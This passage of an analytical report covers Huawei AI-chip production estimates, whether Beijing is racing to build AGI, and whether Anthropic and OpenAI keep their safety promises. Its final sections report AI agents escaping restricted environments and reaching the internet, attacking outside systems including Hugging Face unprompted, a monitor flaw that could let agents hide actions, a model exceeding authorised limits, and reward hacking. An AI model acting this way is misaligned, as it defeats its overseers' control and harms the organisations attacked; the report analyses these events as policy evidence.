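Analysts who want a national total can instead estimate how many chips the factories produce. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei would make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) called that figure much too low and estimated 805,000. Bloomberg's sources gave a number in between, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* (2025). The table also includes later estimates from Epoch AI.

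| Estimate | Output in 2025 | Forecast for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US officials, 2025 | Up to 200,000 | – |
| Bloomberg's sources, 2025 | About 300,000 (910C only) | 600,000 (910C only) |
| Patel and colleagues, 2025 | 805,000 | 250,000–300,000 (910C, Chinese memory only) |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

Estimates of Huawei's output differ partly because some count chips and others count dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculations. Huawei calls its AI chips Ascends. Its best one in 2025, the 910C, contains two dies, while the older 910B contains one. Patel and colleagues' total of 805,000 chips included 653,000 910Cs, so those chips contained about 1.46 million dies. Mistaking dies for chips could therefore almost double Huawei's apparent output. MEXC's *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* (2025) explains that Bloomberg's die totals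 also included dies in storage and allowed for expected failures.

The estimates may also differ in which dies they include. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. Officials who counted only what Chinese factories could make would have reached a much lower total. Kessler gave a total without showing how it was calculated, so this explanation is a guess.

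Teardowns, in which engineers open a chip and identify its parts, support the stockpile theory. The firm TechInsights found TSMC dies in the 910C, along with memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix, according to Particle News' *Teardowns find TSMC and Samsung parts in Huawei AI chips*. But opening a few chips cannot show how many dies Huawei had stockpiled.

Estimates of Chinese production depend on yield, the share of dies that work. Defects fall more or less at random on a wafer, the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut dies, so a large die is more likely to contain one. If *D* is the number of defects per square millimetre and *A* is the die's area:

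yield = e^(−D × A)

In Epoch AI's example, a phone chip of 137 square millimetres has a yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect rate, the formula gives a yield of 18 per cent for a 910C die of 665 square millimetres and 35 per cent for a die of 400 square millimetres, which is about the size Huawei chose for its next chip, the Ascend 950. A wafer would produce more than three times as many working dies at the smaller size. These yields are illustrative, because the real ones are secret.

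### How the memory estimate works

Working dies also need memory before they can be used. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which comes in stacks that sit beside the processor. Patel and colleagues estimated that Chinese companies had obtained 13 million foreign stacks, more than half of them in the month between when the US government announced new controls and when it began enforcing them. A 910C uses eight stacks, so this was enough for about 1.6 million chips.

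Epoch AI estimated how many 910Cs Huawei could still make from the stockpile at the start of 2026. It assumed that Huawei got 80 per cent of the stacks and that 80 per cent of its chips survived packaging, when the dies and memory are joined. Each stack holds 16 gigabytes (GB), so the stockpile was 208 million GB. Huawei had already sold or stored chips containing about 97 million GB, and each new 910C needs 128:

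(208 million × 0.8 × 0.8 − 97 million) ÷ 128 ≈ 280,000 chips

The next table shows how the result changes with the two assumptions.

| Huawei's share of the memory | Packaging yield | 910Cs still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 280,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 556,000 |
| 70% | 80% | 150,000 |
| 70% | 70% | 36,000 |

Raising both assumptions by ten points doubles the total, and lowering just one nearly halves it. The total is this sensitive because it is the difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one causes a proportionally large error in the total.

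Estimates of smuggled memory are even less certain. Two distributors of Samsung products publish their monthly revenue, and Epoch AI treated unusually high revenue as possible sales of restricted memory. It converted the excess into gigabytes by assuming a price of $15 per gigabyte. Revenue could have been high for other reasons, and Epoch AI calls the estimate highly speculative.

### What happened to the forecasts

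Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, which it built up from each source of memory.

| Chip | Source of memory | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Old stockpile and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The Wall Street Journal also reported that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips. This gives only limited support to Epoch AI's total, because half of that total is a Huawei production target reported in the press. *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) gives the target as 750,000 950PRs and expects even that many to fall short of demand. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply could not keep up.

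If 1.5 million is about right, Patel and colleagues were wrong about 2026. They had predicted that Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign HBM, and that output would fall if smuggling stopped. Their estimate of the Chinese HBM supply was close, but they had dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR to use slower memory for the part of running a model that depends least on memory speed. A net assessor would look for this kind of adaptation, which a production forecast can miss.

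Bloomberg's figure of 600,000 910Cs for 2026 also looks too high, since Epoch AI now expects 430,000 and a shift to newer chips. But the year is not over, and Huawei has not published a count to check either forecast against.

Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000 Huawei chips for 2025 is close to Patel and colleagues' 805,000, but it relies partly on their data, so it does not independently confirm their figure. Huawei's revenue is a better check. Tom's Hardware puts its 2025 revenue from AI chips at $7.5 billion, which is about $9,300 per chip if Huawei sold 805,000, or $37,500 if it sold only the American estimate of 200,000. Nvidia charges about $40,000 for a B300, a far better chip, so the American estimate was probably much too low, although the revenue could include other equipment.

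Huawei also said in September 2026 that customers had deployed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910Cs, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each was a full system of 384 chips, that would be at least 384,000 chips. Some of those chips date from 2026, and Huawei has an interest in reporting a large number.

Chip quality changes the comparison with Nvidia more than any of these corrections. Huawei's 1.5 million chips would be about a quarter of the 5.9 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2026, but their combined computing power would equal that of 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million H100 equivalents. Even that share may overstate what Huawei's chips can do, because its software is less mature. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but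 could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

### Electricity

A rough calculation supports Qian's point that extra power cannot replace missing chips, though some observers expect China's electricity supply to make up for its weaker chips. If each of Huawei's 1.5 million chips for 2026 needed 2 kilowatts, including servers and cooling, together they would use 3 gigawatts. China generates more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so doubling its supply would not give Huawei more chips to run.

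Qian concedes that cheap power helps China run less efficient chips. How much it helps depends on the work. Epoch AI assumes that a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000. For work limited by arithmetic, a buyer would need almost seven 950DTs, costing $135,000, to match one B300. If every chip drew 2 kilowatts for four years and electricity cost 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, power would add about $38,000 to the cost of the Chinese chips and $5,600 to the cost of the B300. Even with free electricity, the Chinese system would cost about three times as much.

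The argument is stronger for work limited by memory speed, which includes much of the work of generating a model's answer. Two 950DTs together can read memory as fast as one B300 and cost the same, $40,000. They use twice as much electricity, so total costs would be equal if their power cost half the American price. This assumes that the software is equally good and that Huawei has enough HBM to make the chips.

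Electricity could become more important if the memory shortage eases. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei's output in 2030 would equal 12 million to 18 million H100s. At 2 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, one year's production would need 24 to 36 gigawatts. A country that could connect that much power quickly would have an advantage that China can't use yet.

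## Whether Beijing is racing to build AGI

How China uses its scarce chips depends on what its leaders want from AI. American intelligence agencies assess that China aims to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030, as Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, told Congress in March (*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI*, 2026). She did not mention AGI, and a country could lead by building the best models or by using AI most widely. In their written assessment, the agencies wrote that China was "driving AI adoption at scale" (quoted in Defense One, *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report*, 2026).

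Racing to build AGI here means giving priority to reaching it before the United States, even at the expense of other goals. Beijing's economic targets for 2030 do not show that it is doing this. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) lists the targets as a $100 billion AI industry and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries, and China could meet both without building AGI.

### Four readings of China's aims

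Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, makes the fullest case that China is racing. He starts with the 2017 national AI plan, which included models for general AI among its research aims. In 2018 Xi Jinping urged scientists to enter the "uncharted zones" of AI. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new general AI institute to build agents with core human cognitive abilities. Other cities and provinces followed with their own programmes.

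CSET researchers Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *China's Embodied AI*. They argue that "embodied" AI, which learns by acting in the physical world or a simulation of it, as a robot or a self-driving car does, can serve China both as industrial policy and as a path to AGI. In 2024 China's national standards library issued a guide that grades embodied systems by stages, the last of which is AGI. If the researchers are right, a plan to put robots in factories isn't evidence that Beijing lacks interest in AGI.

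Other analysts think Beijing mainly wants to spread useful AI through the economy. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026), Chan, a Brookings fellow, called China "AI-pilled but not AGI-pilled". Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal was not AGI but a technology that would speed up other sectors. As evidence, he cited national programmes to bring AI into manufacturing, healthcare, education and government services.

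Chan also holds that China is running several races at once, as does Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (March 2026). Chinese developers compete to make models cheaper, win users abroad and put AI into machines, while Beijing pushes for self-sufficiency in chips. The evidence includes results as well as plans. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The Chinese company Unitree made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025. Chinese chips took 41 per cent of the domestic AI chip market that year; before 2023, Nvidia alone had held at least 90 per cent.

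CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) describes China's approach as a "messy and still-developing mix" of readings. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley, and it might never be. China may have no single aim behind its AGI institute, robot subsidies and chip programme. This reading fits the evidence easily, partly because almost any evidence would fit it.

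Johnson and Chan reach different conclusions, but both accept that Beijing wants AI in factories. Johnson calls frontier research and wide deployment "two inseparable pillars" of Beijing's strategy. They disagree about whether AGI is a goal of the leadership at all, and the best evidence would be a case in which Beijing had to give something up for AGI.

### How much each kind of evidence should count

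An analyst can ask how likely a piece of evidence would be if Beijing were racing to build AGI, and how likely it would be if Beijing were not. If the evidence is equally likely in both cases, it should not change anyone's mind.

Take the AI Plus initiative, a national plan that China's cabinet, the State Council, issued in August 2025. Luong (2026), in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, writes that it made widespread adoption the central organising principle of China's AI development. Suppose an analyst begins with a 30 per cent probability that Beijing is racing. Suppose also that a plan stressing applications is 50 per cent likely if Beijing is racing and 80 per cent likely if it is not. These numbers are illustrative. Of 100 possible Chinas, 30 are racing and 15 of those publish such a plan, while 70 are not racing and 56 of those publish one:

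15 / (15 + 56) ≈ 0.21

The plan lowers the analyst's estimate that Beijing is racing to build AGI from 30 per cent to 21 per cent. Johnson would dispute the 50 per cent chance assigned to a racing government publishing this plan. If deployment and frontier research are one strategy, a racing government would be as likely to publish it as any other government, and the estimate should stay at 30 per cent.

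The current five-year plan is harder to interpret. Chan reports that it prioritizes embodied AI and calls for "extraordinary measures" against American export controls, especially on semiconductors. More chips would help Beijing train an AGI, but they would also help it run hospitals and factories, so this call does little to show whether Beijing is racing to build AGI.

Leaders' speeches are weak evidence too, because leaders often talk about winning whatever their plans are. Observers also attend to different parts of the record, as in Yarhi-Milo's Cold War cases. Johnson quotes Xi telling the Politburo, the party's top leadership, in April 2025 to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI, while AEI's *China's AI Strategy* quotes him at the same session calling for the deep integration of AI with industry.

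State funding at first seems to count against a race. RAND reports an $8.2 billion state fund for AI start-ups, and Chan reports a $138 billion venture fund with embodied AI as one key target. Luong cites an estimate that four American technology companies made at least $350 billion in AI capital investments in 2025, while China's major cloud providers made less than $40 billion. Bank of America put the Chinese figure at up to $98 billion, still far below the American one.

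But the American money was private. The federal government spends only a few billion dollars a year on non-defence AI research, so the United States would not appear to be racing either if the test were state funding. Chinese investment may also be low because there are too few chips to buy.

Chip allocation is more informative, because a chip in a ministry's data centre can't help train a frontier model. A government racing to build AGI would probably send its best chips to two or three leading developers. RAND, however, describes China's allocation of AI chips to companies as inefficient. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes scattered data centres competing for the same limited supply, after years of state enterprises and government agencies running their own. It puts China's cloud utilisation rate at about 28 per cent, compared with roughly 60 per cent in the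 United States.

That rate covers cloud computing in general, so it does not show how many AI chips sit idle. The waste could also come from Beijing's weak control over local officials rather than its priorities. Beijing is now building a national network to pool computing power, which would serve either purpose.

Company founders are the most explicit about AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, AI that exceeds human abilities. Johnson treats this as a sign of how the party-state sees AGI. But Wu's company sells computing power and planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. He had commercial reasons to promise a great deal, so his statement is better evidence about Alibaba than about Beijing.

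The table gives illustrative probabilities for each kind of evidence. Every row starts again from 30 per cent.

| Evidence | Likely if racing | Likely if not racing | Probability of racing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| National plan stresses applications | 50% | 80% | 21% |
| Leader calls for winning in AI | 95% | 90% | 31% |
| State spends little on frontier training | 50% | 70% | 23% |
| Chips go to many scattered data centres | 30% | 60% | 18% |
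| Founders talk about AGI | 95% | 80% | 34% |

Treating all five pieces of evidence as independent gives about an 11 per cent chance that Beijing is racing to build AGI. That is too low, because the chip shortage could explain several of them. A government that wanted to race but lacked chips might also stress applications and spend little on large training runs. Luong leaves open whether China's approach reflects "genuine strategic preference or adaptation to necessity". If it is necessity, Beijing's priorities could change quickly once Huawei can make enough chips.

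### What secrecy does to the test

A government racing to build AGI has a reason to hide it, because racing openly might bring tighter export controls. It could publish a plan focused on AI applications as cover. The better Beijing is at hiding a race, the less its public plans reveal about whether it is racing. If concealment raises the probability of a racing government publishing such a plan from 50 to 75 per cent, seeing the plan lowers the analyst's estimate that Beijing is racing only from 30 to 29 per cent.

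The absence of a visible AGI project is weak evidence that none exists, because outsiders might not detect a secret one. If they would detect it 60 per cent of the time, an analyst who initially put the chance of such a project at 30 per cent should lower it to about 15 after seeing nothing. If they would detect it only 10 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall to about 28. A summary of CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warns that the United States and its allies lack the means to gather detailed enough information.

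The possibility that Beijing is racing in secret weakens the case against a race, but it isn't evidence of one. The US Air Force made the mistake of treating secrecy as evidence when it assessed Soviet missiles in 1960. A race would also be hard to hide completely, because Beijing would have to tell officials, universities and companies what to do, and large training clusters need buildings and power. Analysts could watch for chips moving to one or two developers, leading researchers who stop publishing, or a ban on releasing the best models as open weights. China's developers still release many of their strongest models openly. This may suit them commercially, but it would be an odd policy for a state that wants sole possession of AGI.

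On the public evidence, CNAS's mixed reading is the most convincing. CSET found a significant body of Chinese research aimed at AGI among papers from 2018 to 2022, though most of the papers dealt with routine applications. There is much less evidence that China's leadership has sacrificed other goals to pursue AGI.

### Mistakes in reading the documents

Some of the disagreement comes from translation. The Chinese term *tongyong rengong zhineng* literally means "general artificial intelligence", and English writers often translate it as AGI. Luong explains that Chinese documents use the Chinese term for AI with broad abilities, without equating those abilities to human intelligence. CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* avoids "AGI" because the term is ambiguous.

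In December 2023 Inner Mongolia held a competition for applications of *tongyong* AI that drew more than 120 enterprises. Johnson translates the term as AGI and counts the event as part of AGI's rise in Chinese policy. On Luong's reading of the term, it was a contest for useful products. But some evidence of Chinese interest in AGI doesn't depend on how *tongyong* is translated. In the Chinese text that Johnson quotes, Wu used the English abbreviations "AGI" and "ASI", and the Beijing institute's aim of human cognitive abilities is close to what Americans mean by AGI.

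Analysts can also mistake China's ambitions for achievements. In 2014 China aimed to become a global leader in every major segment of the semiconductor industry by 2030. Twelve years later, Chan reports, a Shenzhen laboratory had built a prototype of the most advanced kind of chipmaking machine, but commercial use was probably still years away. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the same House committee that China wants to overtake the United States by 2030 but that "its ambitions outstrip its abilities". The opposite mistake is to assume that a country trailing in AGI research has no interest in AGI.

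Analysts who write about "China" as a single actor can also mistake repeated policy language for a shared view. In March 2025 Premier Li Qiang mentioned embodied intelligence in his annual work report, and about ten provinces and cities reportedly mentioned it or intelligent robots in theirs. Local officials may have shared his view, or they may have copied a phrase that would help them win funds. An analyst who treats each document as independent could count one decision about eleven times. With the earlier numbers, three independent plans focused on applications would cut the probability that Beijing is racing to build AGI from 30 per cent to 9 per cent. If two of them merely copied the third, the probability should fall only to 21 per cent.

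### How Beijing reads American aims

Chinese analysts face the same difficulties when they judge the United States. Writing in China-US Focus, the Chinese scholar Lu Chuanying describes American policy as a continuous effort to lead in AGI, from the Obama administration to the executive orders of July 2025. He treats the Stargate data-centre project as the cornerstone of a government order, while RAND counts it as private investment by OpenAI. After AlphaGo's victory, Chinese military researchers similarly took a company's result as a sign of state power.

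American statements give Chinese readers reason for alarm. The interior secretary, Doug Burgum, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to acquire AGI. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the dominant view in Washington's AI policy circles is that whoever gets AGI first will gain a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. CNAS recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and suggests preparing to steal the technology if China gets it first.

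The commission and CNAS can only advise, and other Americans doubt that fear of China drives policy. David Edelman, a former Obama official, said on the Brookings podcast that the race was more of a rationalisation after the fact in the United States, though he thought it was more deeply rooted in China. A piece in The Wire China argued that the race to AGI is really between American companies, which use the prospect of Chinese AGI as a justification. Beijing can learn little about Washington's aims from talk of a race, which would be common whether Washington wanted to dominate China or just to speed up permits for power stations.

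US export controls are more informative because they reduce American companies' sales. They show that Washington will accept that loss to slow China down, but a government that wanted only to protect itself might do the same. Chan says the controls led Chinese policymakers to make chip self-sufficiency their top priority. Americans who take the pursuit of self-sufficiency as evidence of a race to AGI may be seeing a response to their own government's policy.

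### Whether a state can show restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They doubt that a public promise, the costly signal known as tied hands, would be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Foreign governments usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but a dominant country would have less to fear from them.

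They call this the "power shift" problem. Consequences that restrain a country today may be trivial once AI has made it much richer and stronger. One response is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes it difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten others later. They propose, for example, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide a model's behaviour, and building hardware that prevents AI systems from having certain capabilities. Rivals would still need a way to check that the specification or hardware was genuine, and the more ambitious proposals depend on technology that does not exist.

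A rival's uncertainty makes restraint easier to show. Take the earlier example of a rival that fights when it thinks the chance of domination is above 5 per cent. If it is certain that the United States will gain the power to dominate and sees a 40 per cent chance that Washington would use it, measures that halve this chance leave it at 20 per cent, which is still far too high. But suppose it sees only a 40 per cent chance that such power is possible and a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it:

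0.4 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.08

The same measures would then cut the chance of domination from 8 to 4 per cent, below the threshold for war. These numbers are illustrative too, and a frightened government may not calculate so carefully. Still, the example shows why partial reassurance can be worth having even though no promise is fully credible.

China could use similar measures, but its secrecy makes them harder to verify. If Beijing wanted to show that it was not racing to build AGI, it could let outsiders see how its largest computing clusters are used. The American government would have to persuade its private developers to offer the same access.

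### The dialogue agreed in September 2026

Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. On 25 September, after the two leaders met again, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" (The Express Tribune, *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*, 2026).

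According to the American account, both sides had agreed to the term "super intelligence". Beijing said only that it valued Washington's use of the term. The plainer Chinese name is consistent with the view that Beijing cares more about applications, but a government hiding that it was racing to build AGI would also choose it.

Either government can agree to talk without giving up much. The day after the American announcement, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military and trade talks continue* (2026). A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted to prevent accidents without slowing down.

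The two governments could cooperate on accidents even if both were racing. According to CNAS's *China's AI Rise* (2026), before the May meeting Jacob Stokes and Daniel Remler proposed talks on preventing accidents with military AI without putting unrealistic limits on new weapons. The next exchange in the new dialogue was due by November. The incident channel will provide better evidence of intent if either government uses it to report an embarrassing failure that the other could not have discovered alone.

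## Whether Anthropic and OpenAI do what they promised

AI developers publish more about their intentions than the Chinese government does, and some of their promises are specific enough to check. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to hold back models that they could not make safe, and in 2026 both found that caution could slow them down relative to their competitors.

For each thing the companies did, an analyst can ask what the company gave up to do it, whether outsiders could verify it, and whether a company with only commercial aims would have done the same. If such a company would have, the act is weak evidence of any other motive, by the same likelihood test applied to Beijing.

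### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined levels of model capability and the safeguards each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, was slightly softer: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if scaling outpaced the safety procedures.

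This promise was an example of tied hands, a signal that harms the sender only if the sender breaks it. Anthropic removed it in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. That version contains recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy three more times by 26 May, so anyone checking its conduct has to know which version applied at the time.

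Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for the change. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes Anthropic's main argument that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". By this reasoning, the careful developer would fall behind and lose its influence, and others would still build dangerous models.

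The argument assumes that rivals would not follow Anthropic's example, but Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that they often do. He describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and other companies then become interested in it "almost without fail". A pause would set a company back far more than most safety practices do, so rivals may be less willing to copy it. Still, it is inconsistent for Anthropic to cite its strong influence on rivals as a reason to build frontier models and then treat that influence as negligible when explaining why it won't stop.

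The sincere explanation is that Anthropic expected in 2023 that governments and competitors would come to agree on the risks, and changed its policy when they did not. Anthropic may instead have acted out of self-interest, keeping the promise while it attracted staff and goodwill and required little sacrifice, then dropping it when it threatened to require much more. The commentator Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered all such commitments by AI companies worthless. That goes too far, because Anthropic announced the change, and a secret breach would have been worse. Both explanations support the forecast that Anthropic will not let a voluntary promise put it far behind its rivals.

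Anthropic did pause some work later that year, after its models attacked outside systems during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, a post of 31 August, it reported that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, suspended its riskier environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Anthropic lost training time, but outsiders had no independent confirmation of the pause's length or scope. A company with only commercial aims would also have stopped tests that might get it sued.

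Some delays are involuntary. In June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 within days of its release, citing national security, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). An observer who didn't know about the order might have mistaken the suspension for voluntary restraint by Anthropic.

### Amodei's call to slow down

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that the whole industry should improve its models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without anyone telling them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar aims could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

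Anthropic's chief executive proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) described the access as permanent. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give evaluators the same access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

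Admitting evaluators is risky, since they may see trade secrets and report embarrassing failures. A promise to admit them is easier to verify than most, because the evaluators can describe what they were allowed to see. Anthropic has kept its promise in part. Amodei wrote that evaluators had begun work there by November. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi called the commitment excellent but judged that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had delivered fully employee-like access, partly because both have intellectual property to protect.

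Anthropic would give up much less under the rest of the plan. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company near the front benefits if everyone slows down together, because its rivals have less chance to overtake it. Anthropic had also confidentially filed draft documents for a public offering, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. The offering went ahead on 19 November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*. Investors might like a company that presents its technology as immensely powerful and itself as the responsible owner.

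Commercial motives don't explain the whole essay, however. Few companies about to sell shares would warn that systems like their own could soon cause damage on that scale. Amodei also declined to treat the Hugging Face attack as OpenAI's failure alone, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic.

The best test would be a case where Anthropic held back a finished model while a rival released one. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in the weeks before its share sale. This did not break the September promise, because Amodei had said that pacing does not mean halting training or progress. But that definition makes the promise hard to check, since outsiders can't tell a slower schedule from a company's normal one unless the company publishes its planned speed in advance.

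In November Amodei called a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but added that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI could not be built safely. Anthropic's 2023 policy tied a pause to capability levels and safeguards, whereas the new promise depends on what the company believes. Zvi objects that Amodei does not explain how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong.

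Amodei also claimed that Anthropic had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Zvi thinks Anthropic sometimes makes a near-term sacrifice, sometimes does not, and sometimes has little choice. Anthropic lost a contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms, which is better evidence for Amodei's claim than the essays are.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches "High" must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases it, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development.

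On 7 August 2026 OpenAI determined that its next model, Astra, might have Critical cyber capabilities. For two weeks it paused RL training of the models it meant to release, and it kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also suspended many Astra workloads until it could move them to more secure systems. The company said the new standards had caused significant costs and delays. According to its post *Path to Astra*, it resumed the largest run on 28 August.

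OpenAI also began monitoring much more of its models' use of software tools, which increased the computing power needed for the monitored work by about 20 per cent. The extra computing power is an installment cost, unlike a two-week pause, because OpenAI keeps paying for it as long as the monitoring continues. OpenAI expects staff to stop the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, but outsiders cannot see whether they do.

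The second pause began after a research model exploited a configuration error on 20 September and gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and used teams of agents to look for other ways out. In a statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*, OpenAI admitted that the agents had escaped their restricted environments, moved between systems and reached the live internet. It fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, after an 11-day pause.

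OpenAI did not announce until 23 October that it had resumed training its best models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, outsiders who thought that this training was still stopped were wrong. The day before the announcement, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported that their pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them that it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

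The pauses probably cost OpenAI little in its race with Anthropic. Together they lasted 25 days. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, 25 days is worth about 1 point:

14 × 25 / 365 ≈ 0.96

That is slightly more than the 0.8-point gap between OpenAI and Anthropic on 1 September. The true loss could have been smaller, because some training continued in August, or larger, because the biggest run was delayed the longest.

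A company with only commercial aims would also have had good reason to pause. OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and any of them might sue or take its business elsewhere. The pauses are therefore stronger evidence that OpenAI responds to accidents than that it would give up its position to prevent one.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to attribute to fear of another break-in. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved the public release planned for October because, in internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits users had authorised. OpenAI gave up a flagship release, but this may also have been the best commercial decision, because businesses don't want an agent that exceeds its permissions. Outsiders also had no access to the tests.

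OpenAI had a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, by 19 November, so customers waited at most seven weeks longer than planned. In December the safety start-up Gray Swan published its own tests of how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, or cheating to get a good score, at 0.8 per cent across 25 scenarios. The result fits the view that OpenAI used the delay to improve its model's behaviour, although cheating on a task is different from exceeding permissions.

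As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI did roughly what its framework required once it had identified the danger. But the requirement may change, since OpenAI plans to update the framework as its models improve, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Frontier AI Training Over Safety Concerns After Hugging Face Breach*. An update could tighten the rules, but Anthropic removed its promise to pause when it updated its own.

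### Scoring the promises

Several groups have tried to score whether AI companies keep their promises. In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, including commitments on testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divided these commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored the 16 companies that had signed. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it met the indicator.

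OpenAI scored highest with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored lowest with 13, and the average was 53. OpenAI beat Anthropic by a single indicator, 25 to 24. That lead is too small to tell which company kept its promises better, because the two researchers who independently scored every company initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, about seven per company, before the team settled the differences.

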